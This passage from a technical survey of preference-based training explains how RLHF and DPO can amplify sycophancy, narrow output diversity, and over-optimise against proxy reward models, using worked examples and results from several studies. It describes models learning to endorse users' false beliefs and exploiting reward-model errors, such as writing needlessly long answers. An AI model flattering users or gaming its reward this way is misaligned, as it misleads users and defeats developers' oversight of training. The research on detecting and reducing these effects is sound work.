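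The size of the gap has no effect on best-of-N. If the responses are otherwise equal, the system returns a list whenever at least one of its N draws contains one. With 16 draws and a base rate of one half, that happens 99.998% of the time, whether the reward advantage is 0.64 or 0.01.

### Agreement with the user

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same optimum to work out when training makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. Let g be 1 for a response that endorses the belief and 0 for one that corrects it. Subtracting the average of g under the base policy from its average under π* gives

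change in the rate of agreement = Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / Z,

where the covariance is over the base policy's responses. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of the penalty strength.) Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) among agreeing responses and m₀ the average among correcting ones. Agreement increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

When the penalty is strong, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so agreement grows if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than corrections. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap. When the penalty is weak, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction has a reward of 0.2, while 99% of agreeing responses have a reward of 0 and 1% have a reward of 3, so corrections have the higher average. If the base policy agrees half the time, training lowers that rate slightly, to 49%, when β is 1, but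 raises it to 77% when β is 0.5.

Shapira and colleagues point out that the change is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the base policy's rate of agreement. They conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is effectively safe from this growth, but that protection can fail when β is small. If the base policy agrees 1% of the time and agreement has a constant reward advantage of 0.64, the rate rises to only 1.9% when β is 1, but to 86% when β is 0.1.

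Shapira and colleagues connect the reward gap to the labels using pairs in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them. They average, over all pairs, the log-odds that a labeller chooses the agreeing response. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the mean reward gap is positive exactly when this average is positive. If the labels follow it only roughly, the average has to exceed a margin that depends on the reward model's error. The average can be negative even when most labels favour agreement. Suppose the agreeing response is chosen 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is outstanding. The agreeing response gets 54% of the labels overall, but the average log-odds is −0.09, so training with a strong penalty would slightly reduce agreement.

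Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels favour agreement most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, since that person may hold a mistaken belief expressed in the prompt. They did not test this, and the evidence from existing datasets is mixed. People judged replies in their own conversations in both Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the labels in Chatbot Arena favoured agreement with invalid moral claims much more strongly.

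The paper's experiments use public reward models that had already been trained. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from a test set by Sharma and colleagues and added pressure from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure" or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had a higher average reward than the corrective ones.

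They then applied best-of-N to prompts from each group, using responses from a different model. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward favoured it and fell on the others. Some of this is guaranteed, because best-of-N selects the responses with the highest reward. The more informative result is that a gap measured on responses one model wrote to instructions predicted the outcome for another model's ordinary responses. A version of that second model trained with PPO also agreed with users' mistakes more often than the version before RLHF. None of this tests whether labellers' preferences caused the gap.

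The theory also gives the smallest correction that would stop agreement from growing. When m₁ is larger than m₀, the developer subtracts

λ = β × log(m₁ / m₀)

from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief. If agreeing responses simply score 0.64 higher, λ is 0.64. Among all models that agree no more often than the base policy, the result is the closest in KL divergence to the model that ordinary RLHF would produce. It is still as sycophantic as the base policy, however. The penalty also requires a detector that can tell when the user is wrong and when a response endorses the mistake, and training may exploit the detector's errors. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

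### Familiar text

A reward can also favour text that the base policy was already likely to write. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this is a major cause of mode collapse, the tendency of trained models to give nearly the same answer every time. Asked five times for a joke about coffee, such a model may tell the same one five times. The team cites psychological research suggesting that people like text that is familiar and easy to process, and calls the resulting preference typicality bias. In their model, the learned reward is

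r(y) = true quality of y + α × log π₀(y),

where α measures the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality of y / β).

Any positive α raises the base policy's probabilities to a power greater than 1, which makes common responses more common and rare ones rarer. When many responses are equally good, as with jokes, the quality term does not counter this effect.

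*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from 6,874 pairs of HelpSteer responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, testing whether annotators gave the higher helpfulness rating to the response that was more likely under a base model. The estimates are 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. As the difference in likelihood rose from one standard deviation below its average to one above, the chance of the higher rating rose by 17–19 percentage points.

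These estimates can't be put directly into the formula, because the team measured likelihood as the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole response. Without adjusting for this, an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1 would give an exponent of 6.7. If the base policy told one joke 60% of the time and another 40%, the trained model would then tell the first 94% of the time. With the adjustment, the exponent for two jokes of 20 tokens each is only about 1.3, and the first joke's share rises to 63%. The bias could still have a large effect on responses whose likelihoods differ more. When the difference is one standard deviation, the more likely response gains about 0.35 in reward, which multiplies its odds by about 33 when β is 0.1.

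Responses matched on correctness can still differ in other ways. The more likely response may be clearer or longer, and the regression does not control for length, even though HelpSteer's more verbose responses tended to receive higher helpfulness ratings. The team also checked four preference datasets and found that base models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 51.6–61.7% of pairs. But better answers may often be more likely too, so this result does not isolate a preference for familiar text.

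As a remedy, Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose asking the model for several answers together with their probabilities. This raised the diversity score for jokes from 30.0 to 62.5, although asking only for a list of jokes raised it to 58.8. Trained models can evidently still produce varied answers, but the remedy might work just as well if something other than the labels had caused the collapse.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, September 2026) suggests that preference labels are not always the main cause. The study followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through their stages of training. Models from each stage wrote short stories, and a base model from the other family was used to measure how surprising each token was. Fine-tuning on example answers reduced the surprise by 9.2% for OLMo-2 and 24.9% for Zephyr, before any training on preference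 pairs. After DPO, the reductions were 7.0% and 24.0%, so by this measure preference training did not make the stories more predictable. It did have an effect by another measure, since the DPO stories were more familiar to each family's final model than stories from the previous stage.

Nik Khah and Bahreini also had the models at each training stage judge pairs of stories written by the other model family. If preference training had trained them to prefer predictable writing, the trained judges should have chosen the more predictable story more often than their base models did. When the judges were asked which story was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one rose by as much as one percentage point, though the uncertainty allows for a rise of up to about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. The result suggests that a model can write more predictably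 without favouring predictable writing as a judge. It does not rule out typicality bias in human annotators, since the test used only two small models and stories from ten prompts.

Mode collapse is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measured how often two independent answers to the same prompt match or resemble each other, and divided this by the same figure for human answers. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary less than people's. On survey questions, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 before fine-tuning. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model's programs varied more than people's. Fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions.

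That result concerns fine-tuning on examples, where a model that fits the data perfectly reproduces its variety. If preference labels contain a typicality bias, a model that fits them perfectly reproduces the distribution narrowed by that bias, however many labels there are. Skobelev and colleagues accept that such effects of preference training would persist with more data.

### Random flips and errors that lean one way

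Scattered mistakes shrink a reward gap without reversing it, as long as they affect fewer than half of the labels and people compare the two responses directly. Flipping a random 20% of the labels, for example, turns a 90% preference into 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% and cuts the gap from 2.20 to 1.05. Halving the gap has the same effect on the optimum as doubling β. (With a small dataset, the weaker signal is also easier to lose.)

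Random flips shrink large reward gaps by a greater proportion than small ones, which can change the order of responses that labellers never compared. Suppose a reward model is trained only on pairs that differ in one respect, and that people prefer a true answer to a false one 99% of the time and prefer each of three stylistic features 73% of the time. Without noise, truth adds 4.6 to the reward and the three features together add 3.0, so a plain true answer scores higher than a false one with all three features. If a random 20% of the labels are flipped, truth adds only 1.3 and the three features add 1.7, so the false answer scores higher.

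Errors that always favour the same kind of response can reverse even a direct comparison. In the next example, 60% of careful labellers prefer a short answer to a long one, and the base policy gives each answer half the time. In the last row, a fifth of the labels go to the long answer regardless of which answer the labeller would have preferred on reflection.

| Labels | Labels for the short answer | Reward advantage of the short answer | Short answers after training, β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
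|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98% |
| 20% flipped at random | 56% | 0.24 | 56% | 92% |
| 20% always for the long answer | 48% | −0.08 | 48% | 31% |

In the last row, only 12% of the labels are wrong, because the other 8% in that fifth would have gone to the long answer anyway. In the row above, 20% are wrong. The share of wrong labels is therefore a poor guide to how they will affect the trained model.

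### One reward for people who want different things

A reward can serve many people badly even when every label is right. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a college-admissions chatbot whose customers come mostly from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, so training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention it less.

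Suppose 80% of the customers have high incomes. Leaving out the grant is worth 1 to each of them, while mentioning it is worth 20 to each low-income student. Mentioning the grant is then worth 4 on average, and leaving it out is worth 0.8. But the labels favour leaving it out by 80 to 20, which gives a reward gap of 1.39. If the base policy mentioned the grant half the time and β were 0.1, the trained model would mention it about once in a million answers.

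If the grant were worth only 2 to each low-income student, leaving it out would have the higher average value, but the labels would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone. A reward model does recover it when differences between people act like random noise with the same distribution for every response. The researchers also note that giving great weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous, so ignoring how strong preferences are is not always a fault.

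With more than two responses, the reward model ranks each by its average win rate against the others, which voting theorists call the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give any response any score. When the reward model fits the labels as well as possible, its predicted average win rate for each response equals the actual one, apart from a small correction for any regularisation. A response with a higher average win rate must therefore have a higher reward.

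This can make the majority's favourite lose. Suppose answer A leaves out the grant, B mentions it briefly and C is almost entirely about it. This time 60% of customers have high incomes and rank the answers A, B, C, while the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share won against A | Share won against B | Share won against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
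| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most people prefer A to B, but B gets the highest reward because everyone prefers it to C. The fitted Bradley–Terry model gives B a reward about 0.31 higher than A's. With β at 0.1, training would turn a base policy that gives A and B equally often into one that gives B about 21 times as often as A. If the dataset had compared only A with B, A would have received the higher reward.

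Annotators who understand this can gain by lying. If the high-income customers claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win with 60%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for a similar conflict between the helpfulness and harmlessness labels in HH-RLHF. They tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful response 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. The harmlessness model preferred the harmful response least often, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

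Their remedy is to predict a distribution of rewards for each response, then rank responses by a value near the bottom of that distribution. A response that scores well on helpfulness but badly on harmlessness has a wide distribution and so ranks lower. In one version of the method, ranking this way reduced the preference for harmful responses from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. Predicting distributions did not help by itself, since without the new ranking the method preferred harmful responses more often than the ordinary reward model did (32.1% compared with 25.1%).

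### The same preferences in different proportions

In the example with three answers, the choice of pairs matters because no set of rewards can match all the labels. It can also matter when the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, if the language model cannot express the right answer. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The model has only one adjustable number, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where each response has a probability of one third. It can't make the first response more likely without making the second, the best one, less likely.

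People prefer the second response to the first 73% of the time, and the first to the third 73% of the time. The result of DPO depends on how often each comparison appears in the dataset. The table shows the two extremes, with β set to 1.

| Pairs in the dataset | First response (reward 1) | Second response (reward 2) | Third response (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
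| Only first against third | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
| Only first against second | 19% | 51% | 31% | 1.20 |

In the first dataset, DPO correctly learns that the first response beats the third, but it can fit this preference only by raising θ, which makes the best response rare and lowers the average reward below its level before training. The labels are all correct, and collecting more pairs in the same proportions would not help. RLHF with an accurate reward model would avoid this problem because it would use the rewards of all three responses to adjust θ.

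The imbalance has to be fairly large to cause this reversal. If the other two kinds of pair are equally common, θ moves in the wrong direction only when comparisons of the first and third responses are more than about 3.6 times as common as either other kind. Real language models have billions of adjustable numbers, but they can't set the probability of every possible response independently. Nobody knows how often reversals like this happen in them.

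Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable term for each response so that training can fit preferences that the model alone can't represent. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The model's accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The test did not vary the pair frequencies, so it can't show whether they were the reason DPO did worse.

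## Simulated-annotator experiments on over-optimisation

The formula for the best model under a KL penalty takes the reward as given. But a real reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so some of its scores are wrong. To find out when optimising against those scores starts to do harm, researchers must measure the true quality of responses at many strengths of optimisation. Having people judge the responses would take a great many labels.

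A simulated annotator makes over-optimisation affordable to measure. A large reward model labels the pairs, a smaller reward model trains on those labels, and the researchers optimise against the smaller one. The large model's score counts as the gold reward, and the smaller model's score is the proxy reward. The large model can score any response, so the researchers can see whether the gold reward rises or falls as the proxy reward goes up.

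### Two curves for the gold reward

The design comes from OpenAI, where Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the annotator. It labelled 100,000 pairs, always in favour of the response it scored higher, and the team kept a tenth of them for testing. The proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. In most experiments, the team optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, either with best-of-N or with PPO. Two formulas described how the gold reward changed:

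best-of-N: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and the gold reward is measured relative to the base policy's average. The constant α describes how much optimisation initially raises the gold reward, and β describes how quickly this benefit declines. This β is not the strength of the KL penalty. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 nats for 16 draws and 5.9 for 1,000.

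The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β). With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the peak gain is 1.25, and reaching it takes about 1,400 draws. Sixteen draws give a gain of 0.99, so most of the benefit comes early. The reinforcement-learning curve also has a single peak, at d = e^(α/β − 1), and falls more gently after it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, then ran an experiment up to 60,000 and found that the formula still held. This is stronger evidence than its fit to the original points, which it was chosen to match. The researchers are less sure of the other formula for very light optimisation, since its slope is infinite at zero.

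Larger reward models had a smaller β for both methods, so the gold reward peaked higher and later. The size of the language model mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold reward, so it gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter model, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N to reach its peak gold reward and to go past that peak. A KL limit of 6 nats, for example, therefore allows different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not improve the gold reward at any given divergence. The penalty had a similar effect to stopping the run early, although the team warns that this may depend on the training settings.

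### Why the gold reward falls

Random errors in the proxy reward would not by themselves explain the fall in gold reward. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A response whose proxy reward is 2 above average then has an expected gold reward 1 above average, and one whose proxy reward is 4 above average has an expected gold reward 2 above average. On average, half of the gain in proxy reward is noise, but the expected gold reward still rises with more optimisation.

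Gao, Schulman and Hilton think the fall comes mainly from responses unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were better throughout the training pairs, the proxy may keep rewarding length where it no longer helps. They report seeing optimised models write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

If over-optimisation arises from unfamiliar responses, collecting new comparisons of the optimised model's own responses should help. Under their formula, splitting the same total movement d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β × d × log k to the gold reward. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round.

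### How many comparisons are enough

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely did better than chance, whatever their size. Beyond that, more comparisons led to a higher gold reward and less over-optimisation. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once changed nothing, while using four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no simple rule for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons.

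Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, looked for such a rule by first working out how much a dataset could possibly be worth. In their model, every possible response has its own gold reward, drawn independently from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is a candidate answer to a new prompt with probability p. The dataset contains M comparisons, chosen without knowing the rewards or the new prompt. The base policy also knows nothing about the rewards, so its responses average μ. If the optimised model's KL divergence from it is at most K, then

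gain in average gold reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof sets two upper limits, and the lower one applies. The first comes from the KL divergence. If a distribution is K nats away from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, its mean can exceed the normal distribution's mean by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

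The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average 2pM of those are candidates for the new prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so picking an uncompared one gives an average reward of μ. Even with the exact reward of every compared response, one could do no better than take the best of roughly 2pM random draws, for an expected gain of at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

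Suppose p is 0.001. With 300,000 comparisons, about 600 of the responses in the dataset are candidates for a new prompt, and the ceiling is 3.6σ. With 3 million comparisons, the ceiling is 4.2σ, about a sixth higher. The KL divergence needed to reach the ceiling rises from 6.4 to 8.7 nats, which for best-of-N means increasing the number of draws from about 1,600 to about 16,000.

The ceiling may be out of reach. Aouad and colleagues prove that a dataset comparing every pair within a group of about √(2M) responses can achieve gains of the same form, but the proof requires p√(2M) to be at least 4. When p is 0.001, that takes 8 million comparisons.

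A ceiling on the gold reward also does not imply a later decline. The proxy reward in the proof is the expected gold reward given the data. For any model that chooses responses based on the data, the average proxy reward equals the average gold reward, so optimising harder against the proxy cannot lower the expected gold reward. Limited data alone would make the gold-reward curve flatten. For the curve to turn down, the reward model must also generalise wrongly from the data, for example to responses unlike those in its training data.

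### Testing the ceiling

Aouad and colleagues used Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the annotator and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as the proxies. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, generated 600 responses to each and arranged them in 300 pairs. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then applied best-of-N to 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192. They also tried "tilting", which reweights the sampled responses according to the formula for RLHF's optimum.

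For each dataset size, they recorded the highest gold reward reached at any strength of optimisation, then checked which function of M best described how this maximum grew. The table shows R², the share of the variation that each function explains, for four of the ten settings. In the rows with noisy labels, the annotator chose at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
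|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The gains clearly grow much more slowly than the number of comparisons or its square root. The evidence for √log M over log M is weaker. With exact labels, the tests favoured √log M for the two larger proxies. For the smallest proxy, the difference was never statistically significant, and log M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, curves of each kind drawn through the same end points differ by at most 4% of the total rise, so ten trained models are barely enough to distinguish them.

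The experiment also departs from the theory in ways that make the good fit a little surprising. All the test responses were new, so under the model of independent rewards the comparisons would not have helped to choose between them. The proxies must have generalised from similar responses, and the theory represents such generalisation only through p. Aouad and colleagues also enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from two to 1,000, with 300 comparisons for each. The growth in reward may therefore reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of labels, and collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might produce a different curve.

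### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still over-optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO with two related methods, SLiC and IPO, which apply different losses to the same difference in log-probabilities. IPO's squared loss targets a fixed margin between the two responses, so it does not reward the model for widening the gap beyond that. The preference labels came from an existing dataset, so the true reward was unknown. As a stand-in, the researchers had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with the dataset's own.

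As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. When the KL penalty was weak, the 6.9-billion-parameter models usually performed best after training on only a quarter of the data, and further training made them worse. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately. Of the three methods, IPO was the least affected. The OpenAI formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but so did a parabola in d, so the results support the rise and fall in win rate more strongly than any exact formula for it.

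In DPO, each additional pair also optimises the model further, so a developer who adds data without changing the settings may move the model past its peak. With a separate reward model, developers can finish training it on the comparisons before they decide how hard to optimise against it.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss, which very different models can minimise equally well. Suppose one labeller prefers response A about eating socks, another prefers response B, and the base policy gives A, B and some third response the same probability. The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of A and B change relative to each other. A model that gives each a probability of one half therefore minimises the loss, but so does a model that gives both the same tiny probability and nearly always produces the third response, which nobody has judged. In a toy experiment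 with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

The usual check on training, how accurately a model ranks the preference pairs, would not reveal over-optimisation. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no relation to the model's win rate. For IPO the two were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both. A length penalty did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

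### What flipped labels do

With a simulated annotator, researchers can also choose the share of wrong labels. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters to act as the annotator for summarising and dialogue. They had a 770-million-parameter language model write pairs of responses, corrupted a known share of the labels, and trained the language model on the labelled pairs with DPO. They then measured how often the annotator preferred the trained model's responses to those of the model before DPO.

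The paper's abstract reports that 10 percentage points more noise can lower the win rate by 30 points, a figure that later papers have repeated but that applies only to very noisy data. While fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the drop was 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model overall with 45% of labels wrong, and the win rate fell below one half only when the labels were completely random.

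Simple statistics may explain much of this pattern. If a random fraction η of the labels is flipped, measuring a preference with the same precision takes at least 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels. The factor is about 1.6 at 10% noise, 6 at 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. A little noise therefore does little harm when a dataset has more labels than it needs, but no ordinary dataset is large enough when the noise is close to 50%.

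Gao, Alon and Metzler tested three kinds of label noise. One flipped labels at random, and the other two mostly flipped labels on close pairs. At the same noise rate, all three did similar damage, and strengthening the KL penalty did not help. Discarding close pairs helped with the two kinds concentrated there, even when it removed more than half of the dataset. It did not help with random flips, which affect clear-cut pairs just as often. The filter had an unrealistic advantage because it used the annotator's own scores to decide which pairs were close. When Djuhera and colleagues instead used a public reward model's scores and kept only the pairs with the widest gaps, their benchmark averages fell.

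In the noisy runs by Aouad and colleagues, 33.6% of the labels differed from the exact ones, and the gold reward still grew in much the same way. These errors were mild, because the Bradley–Terry model mostly makes them when the two responses are nearly equal, and the training loss accounts for exactly this kind of randomness. A good fit also describes only the shape of the growth, so the noisy labels could have lowered every point on the curve without lowering R².

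### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Several methods build the possibility of a wrong label into the loss. Let Δ be the reward gap between the response labelled as preferred and the other one, and let η be the chance that the label is wrong. The probability of seeing that label is then (1 − η) × σ(Δ) + η × σ(−Δ), and training minimises

corrected loss = −log((1 − η) × σ(Δ) + η × σ(−Δ)).

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, use a single η for the whole dataset and apply the loss to both reward models and DPO. (Their version of the formula differs only by a constant.) Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, apply the loss to DPO and let η vary from pair to pair. They estimate η during training from the lengths of the responses, their probabilities under the model and the current reward gap.

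The correction weakens the influence of labels that strongly contradict the model's scores. When a label contradicts the scores by 5, the ordinary loss gives the pair a weight of 0.99 in the next update. With η at 0.2, the corrected loss gives it 0.02. This helps if the label is a mistake, but like the filters in the dataset audits, the correction also discounts careful labels that contradict a bias the model has learned.

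Both teams tested their methods by flipping labels in existing datasets. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B and flipped labels at random. Xu and colleagues trained Pythia 1B and flipped the label of every pair that passed a threshold based on features such as the lengths of its responses. One of their datasets was HH Golden, a version of Anthropic's data in which the preferred and rejected responses differ much more. Another language model judged the trained model against the model before preference training, and the table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won.

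| Experiment | DPO, no added flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped | Corrected loss, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liu and colleagues, HH-RLHF | 85.4 | – | 80.4 | 69.8 | 85.6 |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 72.2 | – | 64.6 | 56.1 | 77.2 |
| Xu and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 67.0 | 60.1 | 56.4 | 64.4 | 69.8 |
| Xu and colleagues, HH Golden | 87.0 | 34.1 | 30.0 | 26.9 | 78.6 |

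The corrected losses did much better than ordinary DPO when many labels were wrong, but modelling the errors doesn't explain all of the gain. On the Reddit summaries without added flips, Wang, Liu and colleagues' method won 86.3% of comparisons, 14 points more than DPO, but IPO, which makes no allowance for wrong labels, won 86.5%. DPO may have been trained past its peak on this dataset, in which case any gentler loss would have helped. With 40% of labels flipped, the corrected loss beat IPO by 8 points, so the correction probably mattered there. On UltraFeedback without added flips, Xu and colleagues' loss did no better than DPO.

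The design of Xu and colleagues' simulation also favoured their method. They used a logistic formula to choose which labels to flip, and their method estimated the flips with another logistic formula that used some of the same features. Real annotators' mistakes may not follow any formula this simple.

A developer also has to choose η. Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that setting it too high is safe, but their proof assumes that without noise the better response would win every time. Suppose instead that 73% of people really prefer A, 27% really prefer B, and no one makes a mistake. The correct reward gap is 1. Because the corrected loss treats the minority's preferences as errors, it produces a gap of 2 when η is 0.2, and the gap grows without limit when η is 0.27 or more.

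### Why the damage differs between experiments

When Xu and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels, performance fell by 53 points on HH Golden and 7 on UltraFeedback, while Gao, Alon and Metzler found losses of less than 10 points at the same rate. The two studies flipped labels differently. In Gao, Alon and Metzler's data, the better response in every pair was still more likely to be labelled as preferred. Xu and colleagues' rule flipped every pair of a certain kind, which teaches the model a consistent but wrong preference for those pairs.

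How much that lesson matters depends on how similar the paired responses are. Xu and colleagues point out that DPO is most fragile when the preferred and rejected responses come from clearly different sources, as in HH Golden. With 10% of that dataset's labels flipped, the model still ranked 93.5% of clean test pairs correctly, but the responses it generated lost about two thirds of their comparisons. One explanation, which the paper does not test, is that the model learned to imitate the rejected responses for the kind of answer it usually writes, and to rank other kinds correctly. Gao, Alon and Metzler's pairs came from a single model, so the two responses were more alike, and even a wrong label favoured a response the model might have written anyway.

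The experiments also start from different levels of noise. With a simulated annotator, 0% means every label is right by definition. HH-RLHF already contains wrong labels, perhaps a quarter if the earlier estimate from human agreement is correct. Flipping a random 20% of labels would then leave 35% wrong, and flipping 40% would leave 45% wrong. For UltraFeedback, Xu and colleagues used the full dataset when they flipped no labels but removed pairs with similar scores before flipping any, so the first two figures in that row come from different data.

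Some of the variation has no obvious explanation. DPO's win rate on UltraFeedback rose from 56.4% to 64.4% as the share of flipped labels went from 20% to 40%, even though its accuracy in ranking pairs fell from 58.6% to 51.9%. With differences like this, the same increase in noise is unlikely to change performance by the same amount on every dataset.

### Combining several reward models

Another defence against over-optimisation is to train several reward models and combine their scores. The developer can average the scores, or use the lowest so that a response has to satisfy every model. In 2023, Coste and colleagues reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that this helps. Eisenstein and colleagues qualified this the same year in *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking*.

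An ensemble can reduce only the errors that its members don't share. Suppose five reward models make errors of the same typical size. If the errors are independent, averaging the scores cuts the error variance to 20% of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging cuts the variance only to 60%, and adding more models can't bring it below 50%. Using the lowest score instead of the average has the same weakness, because if all five models overrate a response, even the lowest score is too high.

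Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share errors, because each learns any bias in the labels, whatever its random starting point. On average, the four Skywork-trained reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured padded answers that most people disliked, so combining their scores would probably have left much of that bias in place. Training each model on labels from different people would remove more errors, but not those that all the people share.

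### A gold standard with no human biases

When a reward model serves as the annotator, its scores define which answers are better. Even if it has learned from its own training data to score longer answers higher, those answers count as better in these experiments. The measured gap between proxy and gold reward therefore includes errors from having too few comparisons or too small a proxy, but not the difference between what annotators choose and what they would want on reflection. Gao, Schulman and Hilton call this the main limitation of their work. With human labellers, answer quality could start to fall while a gold reward of this kind was still rising.

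The simulated annotator may also be too easy to imitate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that reward models tend to resemble each other, and their annotator and proxies were all versions of GPT-3. A proxy that makes the same errors as the annotator will match its judgements of unusual responses even where a person would judge differently, so the peak would come later than it does with people. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by using an annotator from the Llama family and proxies from the Qwen family.

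To find the peak in a real training run, a developer would need people to compare responses from many points along the run. Gao, Schulman and Hilton wrote in 2022 that researchers had often observed over-optimisation but had not measured it carefully, because human labels were too expensive. The later experiments described here also used language models or reward models as judges. Anthropic's comparison of two reward models trained on separate halves of its data showed when their scores began to diverge, which is not necessarily when people began to like the answers less. A developer working with human labels cannot use the fitted curves to find the peak either, because α and β have to be estimated from gold rewards, which the developer does not have.

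## Training runs that change the source of prompts or responses

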